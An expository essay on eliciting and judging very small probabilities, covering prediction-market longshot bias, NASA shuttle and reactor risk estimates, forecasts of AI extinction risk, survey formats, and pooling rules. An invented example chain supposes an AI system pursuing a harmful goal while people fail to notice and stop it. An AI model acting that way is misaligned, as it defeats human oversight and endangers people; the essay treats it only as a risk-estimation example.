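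*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If the loss were the same at every price in that range, an event priced at 5% would happen only about 2% of the time.

How much of that is misjudgement? Three other causes could make cheap contracts lose money:

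- **Fees.** Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer $0.07P(1-P)$ dollars per contract, where $P$ is the price. At 5 cents that comes to a third of a cent, or 7% of the stake. People who posted offers paid no fee, and they showed the same bias to a lesser degree.
- **Tied-up money.** To bet against an event priced at 4 cents, a trader has to pay 96 cents for a contract that pays a dollar. If the contract takes a year to settle and a savings account pays 4%, even someone certain that the event won't happen gains nothing by betting. The price can then stay at 4 cents without anyone believing it. Over ten days, however, the lost interest is only about a tenth of a cent, and Bürgi and colleagues looked at prices from the last ten days.
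- **The smallest price.** Nobody can trade on Kalshi below 1 cent. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, anyone who buys it at that price loses 99% of their money on average.

Fees and interest are too small to explain a 60% loss. The minimum price may explain more of it, since even the cheapest contract is overpriced for an event with a probability below 1%. Interest matters more for distant events. Bürgi and colleagues cite research on InTrade, an older market, where longshots were overpriced long before the closing date but not near it. For this reason alone, a market price for a catastrophe ten years away would be nearly useless.

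Even without these frictions, a price can differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a simple model in which traders put all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, a price of $p$ is compatible with an average belief anywhere from $p^2$ to $2p-p^2$, or from 0.25% to 9.75% at 5 cents. In their own model, modest disagreement among traders and a small tendency to overstate low probabilities together reproduce the losses, so the bias need not be large.

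Polymarket gives a less tidy picture. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end. For contracts below 10 cents, the answer depends on how one takes the average:

| Method of averaging | Return | 95% interval | Actual frequency minus price |
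|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Every market counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

An event here may include many markets, such as one for each candidate in an election. Returns on longshots tend to be worse in events with many markets and in events that attract a lot of longshot money. In the typical event, then, low-priced contracts were slightly underpriced.

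In the middle row, buyers lost money even though the contracts paid out more often than their prices implied. Two invented markets show how this can happen. In one, a contract costs 1 cent and the true chance is 0.5%, so the buyer loses 50% on average. In the other, a contract costs 9 cents and the true chance is 10%, so the buyer gains 11% on average. The average return across the two is −19%, but the average true chance is 0.25 percentage points higher than the prices imply. Whether traders overstated these probabilities therefore depends on whether one measures errors as ratios or as differences, and the scoring rules differ in the same way.

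The results also vary by subject. Cheap contracts on politics lost 16% with every market weighted equally and 46% with every dollar weighted equally. Cheap contracts on sports made money under both methods, although the margins of error include zero. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on the two platforms, likewise found that political prices were too close to 50%, which makes longshots too expensive. It found that short-term weather prices were too far from 50%.

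Fees and tied-up money don't explain the losses on Polymarket either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses in markets without reported fees, and the losses were no smaller where traders could use the same deposit to back several bets. The losses also weren't limited to beginners.

Some of the bias seems to come from a preference for betting that something will happen. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, also found overpricing in sports bets that pay only if several teams all win. These bets cost more than the separate prices multiplied together, and the gap grew with each additional team. Because the separate prices were accurate, Moshrefi attributes the gap to a markup on the combined bet, so it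 may reflect sellers' margins more than buyers' beliefs.

Market prices suggest that people overstate chances of a few per cent in some subjects, perhaps by a factor of about two. The prices don't go low enough to show what traders believe about much rarer events.

### Space shuttles and nuclear reactors

Engineers and managers have sometimes been far too optimistic about their own machines. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

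The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them, or 1 in 68. The record makes it possible to compare the two ends of the range:

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses | Chance of exactly one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 24% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 0.00009% | 0.11% |

The full shuttle record favours the engineers' figure by about 260,000 to 1. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Feynman asked for estimates only after a disaster, and judging forecasts only after disasters makes pessimists look good. But the flights after Challenger, including the loss of Columbia in 2003, still favour the engineers' figure by about 330 to 1.

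The record of earlier rocket flights would have helped the managers. Feynman describes a range safety officer who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Better technology and special care might bring that close to 1 in 100. In one document, NASA instead treated a safety goal as a forecast, reasoning that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success had to be very close to 1.

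The nuclear record is more ambiguous. In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, so the expected number of accidents at that rate was about 0.7. There had been at least three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right and the accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 4%.

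However, the study covered only two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. American reactors had one such accident in roughly 4,000 years of operation, which had an 18% chance of happening if the estimate was right. (Three cores melted at Fukushima, but one tsunami caused all three, so they count as one accident.) The estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of four, a far smaller error than the shuttle managers'. An official review in 1978 had sensibly concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the margins of error were much too narrow.

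### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Calculated probabilities can be too low even if everyone involved is careful and honest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

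$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

The report supplies only $P(X\mid A)$, here one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the cause would almost certainly be something the authors had overlooked.

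A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

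Flaws can enter through the background theory, the model built on it, or the calculations. The American designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance that a collider in New York would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

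The analysis relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to observe it if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger is larger.

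Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an analysis should raise a tiny estimate, even though the analysis could be wrong in either direction. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The same doubt hardly matters for an estimate of 10%. They accept that their own argument may be flawed, but even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is wrong should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

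Ord and colleagues admit that $P(X\mid \text{not }A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is the most difficult part to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example is only two in a billion, and the correction barely matters. It could be that low, since many flawed proofs of safety concern things that are perfectly safe. The formula shows that nobody should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, but choosing a replacement requires a separate judgment.

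Several independent arguments can also bring the estimated risk back down. Physicists argued that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably carry an electric charge, and that if they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, we would already see the damage in dense stars. A mistake in one argument doesn't undermine the others unless they share an assumption.

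The official can use the formula on the expert who said 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose that number comes from a model, and the official thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and a 1% chance of a catastrophe if it is. The formula then raises the probability a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. With the same doubts, the other expert's 1 in 100 stays the same. But the official should first ask whether the low number already allows for mistakes, since an expert paid by a proper scoring rule has a reason to include them.

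### How did forecasts about AI turn out?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about 8 times as high. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a 200-fold difference.

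Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much through discussion over four months, although the tournament gave both a reason to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

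Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
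| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result in July 2025 was the most striking surprise, but one surprise can't show that superforecasters understate small probabilities. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to thirty unrelated events, there is a 50% chance that at least one will happen, and people will write about the one that does.

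Four surprises in the same direction are more informative. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts', which favours the experts by 65 to 1. But the outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on how quickly AI improved. If they amounted to a single event, the evidence would favour the experts by perhaps 4 to 1. Most likely, both groups made a single large error about the speed of AI progress, and the superforecasters' error was larger.

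Both groups gave too little probability to change in AI, but on other questions they expected too much change. The typical superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the typical expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also less accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

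Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also found no significant link between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't tell from the scores whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. With 38 questions, most about quite different subjects, only a strong link would have shown up.

A mistake about the speed of AI progress can still carry over to estimates of catastrophe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median estimates for 2030 are 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 2.3% chance should put the overall risk at about 0.1%. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should put the risk at 0.54%, about five times as high, even though the two agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

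This panel's questions are about particular scenarios, so its forecasts will be easier to learn from than a single number for the whole century. Some of the XPT's own questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Why the errors run both ways

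Asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff describe an experiment in which people who had imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested then rated this as more probable. A question about an AI catastrophe has a similar effect because it supplies the scenario but leaves the respondent to think of the ways it might not happen. The question's format also matters, and it greatly changed the typical answer in the XPT's survey of the public.

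Careless answers also push the average up, because a probability can't go below zero. Suppose 19 people correctly say 1 in 1,000,000 and one person, in a hurry, says 1%. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times too high, and no underestimate could cancel the error. The median would still be 1 in 1,000,000.

An expert who has worked out a low probability can err in a different way, by overlooking some of the ways things could go wrong. The expert has judged each known way improbable, but has implicitly given any others a probability of zero. The shuttle managers, the bomb designers and the people who gave odds of 100 to 1 all failed to account for the possibility that they were mistaken.

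Stories about confidently dismissed risks probably make understatement look more common than it is. People remember the engineers who said a disaster was impossible the year before it happened, but they rarely write about the thousands of correct assurances that a bridge would stand. The market data don't have this problem, because they include the events that never happened, and in those data people overstate tiny probabilities more often than they understate them.

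To check for both errors, the official can ask the expert who said 1 in 1,000,000 what would have to be wrong with the analysis for the catastrophe to happen, and how likely that is. The official can ask the expert who said 1 in 100 for the probabilities of other remote disasters too. Anyone who gives 1% to each of 300 separate disasters in the next ten years is predicting that about three of them will happen.

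## How should people be asked for a probability below one per cent?

The format of a question about a tiny probability can change the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand, and nobody has yet shown which format is most accurate for catastrophes. Very small answers are awkward to give as percentages and easy to give as odds such as "1 in X", but some people who are offered odds just pick the smallest probability listed. Breaking the event into more likely steps avoids asking for tiny numbers, though the result depends heavily on which steps people think of.

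### When 5% became 1 in 15 million

The organisers of the XPT also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When the survey asked for percentages, the median answers fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The organisers then surveyed the same group again and showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). This time respondents gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

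| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If an official setting a prevention budget multiplied the median answers about AI by eight billion lives, they would expect 160 million deaths using the percentages and about 270 deaths using the odds. AI's share of the total risk was similar in both formats, at 40% of the median total with percentages and 50% with odds. People may have had a steadier view of how the risks compare than of how large they are.

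The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which change affected the answers. Being asked a second time may also have suggested to people that their first answers were too high. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the causes by showing some people the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and asking others to answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on 5.

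Three older experiments suggest that the answer format and comparison risks both matter. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), people estimated the likelihood of unlikely hazards either as "1 in x" or as "x in 100,000". The format strongly affected their answers, and showing them comparison risks did not shrink the difference. The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates for likelier hazards less, but they didn't make people's estimates agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

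The lower answers in the XPT survey may not have been any closer to what people believed. Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that when his team removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. These respondents may have been badly calibrated, or they may have meant only that the risk was very low.

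Asking for percentages can push answers too high. Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, then put it at about 15%. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans who answered in percentages, the median chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, the same as in the XPT's percentage version. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of about 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

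Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them than on the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If the change of format moved AI experts' answers by a third as many orders of magnitude as it moved the public's, their median for extinction caused by AI would drop from 3% to about 0.04%.

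### Scales that leave room near zero

Most surveys ask people to type a number between 0 and 100. Many people type 50 when they mean "no idea", because "fifty-fifty" is a common way to express uncertainty. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared this format with two others among 5,366 Dutch adults, who estimated their chances of events such as dying within ten years or catching the flu. One group typed a number, another clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, and a third clicked on the same line and then refined their answer in a magnified view that covered half a percentage point on either side of their first click.

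Both lines reduced the use of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. The answers also seemed slightly more valid, and respondents liked the plain line best. But validity was measured by how well answers correlated with people's health and behaviour, and those correlations would be the same if everyone's answers were a hundred times too high. The software also recorded percentages to only two decimal places, so the smallest answer above zero was 1 in 10,000.

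*A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2000) introduced the magnified view to measure how patients see small health risks. Its scale enlarges the part between 0% and 1%, which makes very small probabilities easier to mark. On an ordinary line 20 centimetres long, a probability of 1 in 10,000 lies a fiftieth of a millimetre from zero. But critics objected that the enlarged section itself draws people towards low answers.

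A two-step question avoids most of this. Everyone answers on an ordinary line, and only those who answer between 0% and 1% see the enlarged section. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) tested more precise answers in this range with questions about swine flu. They point out that an answer of 0% can come from someone who feels invulnerable or from someone rounding down a small number. The two-step version produced fewer zeros, and its answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour. It is one of the few formats with evidence that the extra precision isn't just noise, though that evidence covers only risks that people face in their own lives.

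Odds and frequencies let people write much smaller numbers, but each version makes some answers more likely. Someone with only a vague idea who types 100 gives 1% on a "1 in x" scale and 0.1% on an "x in 100,000" scale. Psychologists have often recommended frequencies, such as "10 out of 100", over percentages, but *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a weather experiment in which people understood forecasts better as probabilities. Chances like 10% are common in weather forecasts, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about chances like 1 in 1,000,000.

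A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same amount of space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes using $-\log_{10}p$, so that 1 in 1,000 becomes 3, 1 in 1,000,000 becomes 6, and winning the Powerball jackpot becomes 8.1. These numbers are easy to remember, but they make a tenfold drop in risk look small, such as a change from 5 to 6. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites research in which experts misread logarithmic scales, and other work in which people had particular trouble with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴, so labels such as "1 in 1,000" are probably safer.

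A logarithmic scale also has no zero, so the designer has to choose where it ends. The midpoint is 1 in 10,000 if the scale runs from 1 down to 1 in 100 million, but 1 in a million if it runs down to 1 in a trillion. People who know little tend to guess near the middle, as they did with the causes of death, so the choice of endpoint alone could change their answers a hundredfold.

Words don't solve the problem either. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale with both numbers and phrases, which helped medical experts supply the many probabilities in a model of oesophageal cancer. The lowest phrase was "(almost) impossible". That phrase may be precise enough for a treatment decision, but the official's two experts could both choose it.

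### Comparing with events of known frequency

Before asking for a number, the official can ask whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than some familiar event. Karger tried this in the interview with Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in 1,000,000. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Karger stressed that nobody knew whether such hints help on average.

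With nine reference events a factor of ten apart, from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, four comparisons can place any answer between two neighbouring events. The expert can then narrow it down. A reader of Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggested a version that requires no knowledge of reference events such as lightning strikes, in which people first choose the order of magnitude and then a number within it.

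The reference events need exact definitions. The XPT's 1 in 300,000 is the chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, while the similar figure in *The Improbability Scale*, 5.4 or about 1 in 250,000, is the chance of being struck within a single year. For a question about ten years, the official would need to convert every example to that period. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give yearly risks of death in the United States of 1 in 3.5 million for terrorism, 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. Over ten years, at the same rates, these become about 1 in 350,000, 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 900,000.

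Some people choose the lowest number they see, so the official could also show different experts different sets of examples. If the answers vary with the examples, the official learns how much the questionnaire influenced each estimate.

The institute has begun to test such methods on questions with known answers. Morris describes a plan to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but he didn't know whether the result would hold up.

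### Choosing between bets

An expert can also reveal a probability without stating one. The official offers a choice between two bets with the same prize. The expert wins the first if the event happens, and the second by drawing the only red ball from an urn of 10,000. An expert who prefers the urn must think the event is less likely than 1 in 10,000, so the official adds balls until the expert has no preference between the bets. Because the prizes are the same, risk aversion doesn't affect the choice, whereas under the log score a risk-averse expert may inflate a tiny probability.

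Decision analysts often replace the urn with a wheel that has a coloured sector, but on a wheel 30 centimetres across, a sector for 1 in 1,000 is less than a millimetre wide at the rim. The expert also has little reason to think carefully, because with a prize of 1,000 dollars, confusing 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 100,000 costs at most nine cents on average. If the event is human extinction, any sensible expert will choose the urn, because nobody would be alive to collect the other prize, so the official can use this method only as a thought experiment.

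### Breaking the event into steps

Few people have any feeling for the difference between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250,000, but they can reason about chances of 5% or 40%. An expert can therefore divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Here is an invented chain for the next ten years:

| Step | Chance, given the steps above |
|---|---|
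| Developers build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe | 40% |
| Such a system pursues a harmful goal | 10% |
| People fail to notice and stop it | 5% |
| It kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2% |

Multiplying the four gives

$$0.4\times0.1\times0.05\times0.02=0.00004,$$

or 1 in 25,000. The expert never had to think about a number smaller than 2%.

Errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high. Respondents can also easily forget the words "given the steps above". For example, people might stop 95% of misbehaving AI systems in general but only 70% of those powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Changing the third row from 5% to 30% raises the answer to about 1 in 4,200.

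Long chains can also push the answer down, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 99% chance and someone estimates 90% for each, the product is about 35% instead of about 90%. In a 2021 report on AI that seeks power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

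The chain above covers only one path to disaster. If another path, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total is 26 times the chain's estimate. People are bad at noticing such omissions. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

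The official should always ask for the chance of a catastrophe by a path nobody has listed, even though the answer will probably be too low. It also helps to ask for the total separately and have the expert explain any difference from the sum of the paths. Readers of Morris's post also suggested telling experts what their answers imply about each other. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would hear that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and could then revise either number.

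Steps can describe severity as well as causes. The XPT included questions about disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity and about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of people to meet that definition. Someone who pictures 99.9% of people dying is still picturing eight million survivors. One reader suggested adding questions about the levels in between, so that forecasters could estimate how likely a disaster at each level is to reach the next.

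In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use steps for a different purpose. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions whose answers would change those people's views of AI risk. The event in such a question may have a probability of 10% or 20%, and the question may resolve within a few years. It can show why two experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, but it doesn't give the official that probability.

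### How the list of possibilities changes the answer

Describing an event in more detail usually makes people give it a higher total probability. In 1994, Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random American's death had an unnatural cause, and the students said 32%. When other students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, their answers added up to 53%. The true figure was about 8%, so the more detailed question made a large overestimate worse.

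Fox and Clemen found a related effect in 2005. People seem to start by dividing the probability equally among the options they are shown, and then adjust too little. In the five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

A small bias of this kind can overwhelm a tiny probability. Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, but their answer gives 1% of the weight to an equal split among the options:

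| Options on the form | Equal share for catastrophe | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 | 0.50% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 3/4 | 0.75% |
| Catastrophe; nine outcomes without one | 1/10 | 0.10% |

All three answers are at least a thousand times too high. On an ordinary question with a true probability of 30%, the same bias would change the answer by less than half a percentage point. The official could give different experts different lists of options to see whether their answers change with the number of options. If they do, the answers are probably poor evidence about the risk.

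Detail can lower an estimate if it comes with numbers. Karmarkar and Kupor reported in 2023 that people who saw the low probability of each path to an outcome judged the outcome to be less likely. They thought the small numbers made people think "unlikely". Ingendahl suggests instead that some people break the rules of probability when they combine the numbers. For example, if ten paths each have a 1% chance and only one can happen, the total is 10%, but someone who averages them will say 1%. The official can avoid this by asking the expert for each path's probability and doing the arithmetic.

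### Framing in surveys of AI experts

Specialists' answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, one group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Spelling out a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. The difference could also be smaller than it looks, since many people round to 5% or 10%, and a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

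The same survey produced a much larger gap on timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The questions differ, but a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap looks like an effect of the wording.

Surveys can also fix a date, such as 2040, and ask for the chance that something will happen by then, or fix a probability, such as 10%, and ask for the year by which the chance reaches it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) randomly assigned people one of these formats for a question about when AI might have subjective experiences. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to predict earlier dates when the probability is fixed.

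Fixing the probability and asking for the matching quantity is attractive for very small risks, because the questioner supplies the tiny number. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people answer questions in both formats over several surveys, and answers were more reliable when the probability was fixed. The questions were about ordinary quantities, though. It isn't clear that someone who can't judge whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 can judge which death toll has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded.

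### Do structured protocols help?

Engineers and government agencies often collect expert estimates through a formal procedure. Three of the best known work quite differently:

- In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each, they give a range with a 5% chance of a lower value and a 5% chance of a higher one, plus a middle value. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight on the questions that matter.
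- SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, has experts write down their own estimates before a facilitator leads a discussion. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it all.
- IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss them and make new private estimates, which the organiser averages.

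Asking experts for private estimates first keeps a confident speaker from setting the number for everybody, and discussion can then reveal that people understood the question differently. Cooke's method, which weights experts by performance, has the most direct evidence of accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2017) reanalysed 33 studies and found that it usually beat equal weighting on calibration questions not used to set the weights.

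Ten calibration questions can't test a claim about 1 in 1,000. Suppose an expert gives upper limits that the true values should exceed 1 time in 1,000, but they actually exceed them 1 time in 50. There is still an 82% chance that all ten true values will fall within the limits, compared with 99% for an expert whose limits are exactly right. Using hundreds or thousands of shared questions, as in the calculations in an earlier section, would be a better test, but few busy specialists would answer that many.

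Good answers about the middle of a distribution also provide little information about its tail. Suppose an expert estimates the number of deaths from AI accidents over the next decade, with a median of 10 and a 5% chance of more than 1,000. The official wants to know the chance of at least 800 million deaths. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, fits both answers and gives a chance of about 1 in 25 billion. A power law also fits both answers but gives about 1 in 18,000. Asking more questions about the median would not show which curve to use.

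Similar doubts apply to superforecasters. The statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues have criticised forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to assess extreme risks, and needed questions that resolve quickly. They say the programme aims for a high rate of correct warnings with few false alarms, while Taleb's approach accepts many false alarms to catch systemic risks.

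Some people can distinguish a probability of 0.00004 from one of 0.00008 if they have something to calculate with, such as the number of tickets sold in a lottery. For AI catastrophes, they need a sound model of the risk.

### Pooling the answers

The official needs a way to combine answers from several experts. Suppose three experts say 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean is 0.34%, and the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Using the arithmetic mean gives about 34 times as many expected deaths. If the two lower answers were both 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 5 million.

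Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2021 that every proper scoring rule has a matching method for pooling forecasts. The Brier score matches the arithmetic mean, and the log score matches logarithmic pooling, which is nearly the same as the geometric mean for tiny probabilities.

Their result follows from the weight function $\omega$. Let $g(q)$ be how much worse a report of $q$ scores if the event doesn't happen than if it does, or $S(q,0)-S(q,1)$. Since $S(q,0)$ rises with slope $q\,\omega(q)$ and $S(q,1)$ falls with slope $(1-q)\,\omega(q)$, the slope of $g$ is simply $\omega(q)$. Now compare the pooled forecast's score with the experts' average score. Raising the pooled forecast improves its score if the event happens and worsens it if not. The guaranteed advantage over the average expert is therefore greatest when the advantage is the same either way, which requires

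$$g(q)=\frac{g(p_1)+\dots+g(p_n)}{n}.$$

For the Brier score, $g(q)$ is a constant plus $2q$, so $q$ is the ordinary average. For the log score, $g(q)$ is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, the logarithm of the odds. With the three experts above, the log pool's log score is 0.0033 better than the experts' average log score, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

The same formula works for the tail-weighted rules with $\omega(t)=t^{-\alpha}$:

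| $\alpha$ | Matching method | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | 1 in 297 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 |
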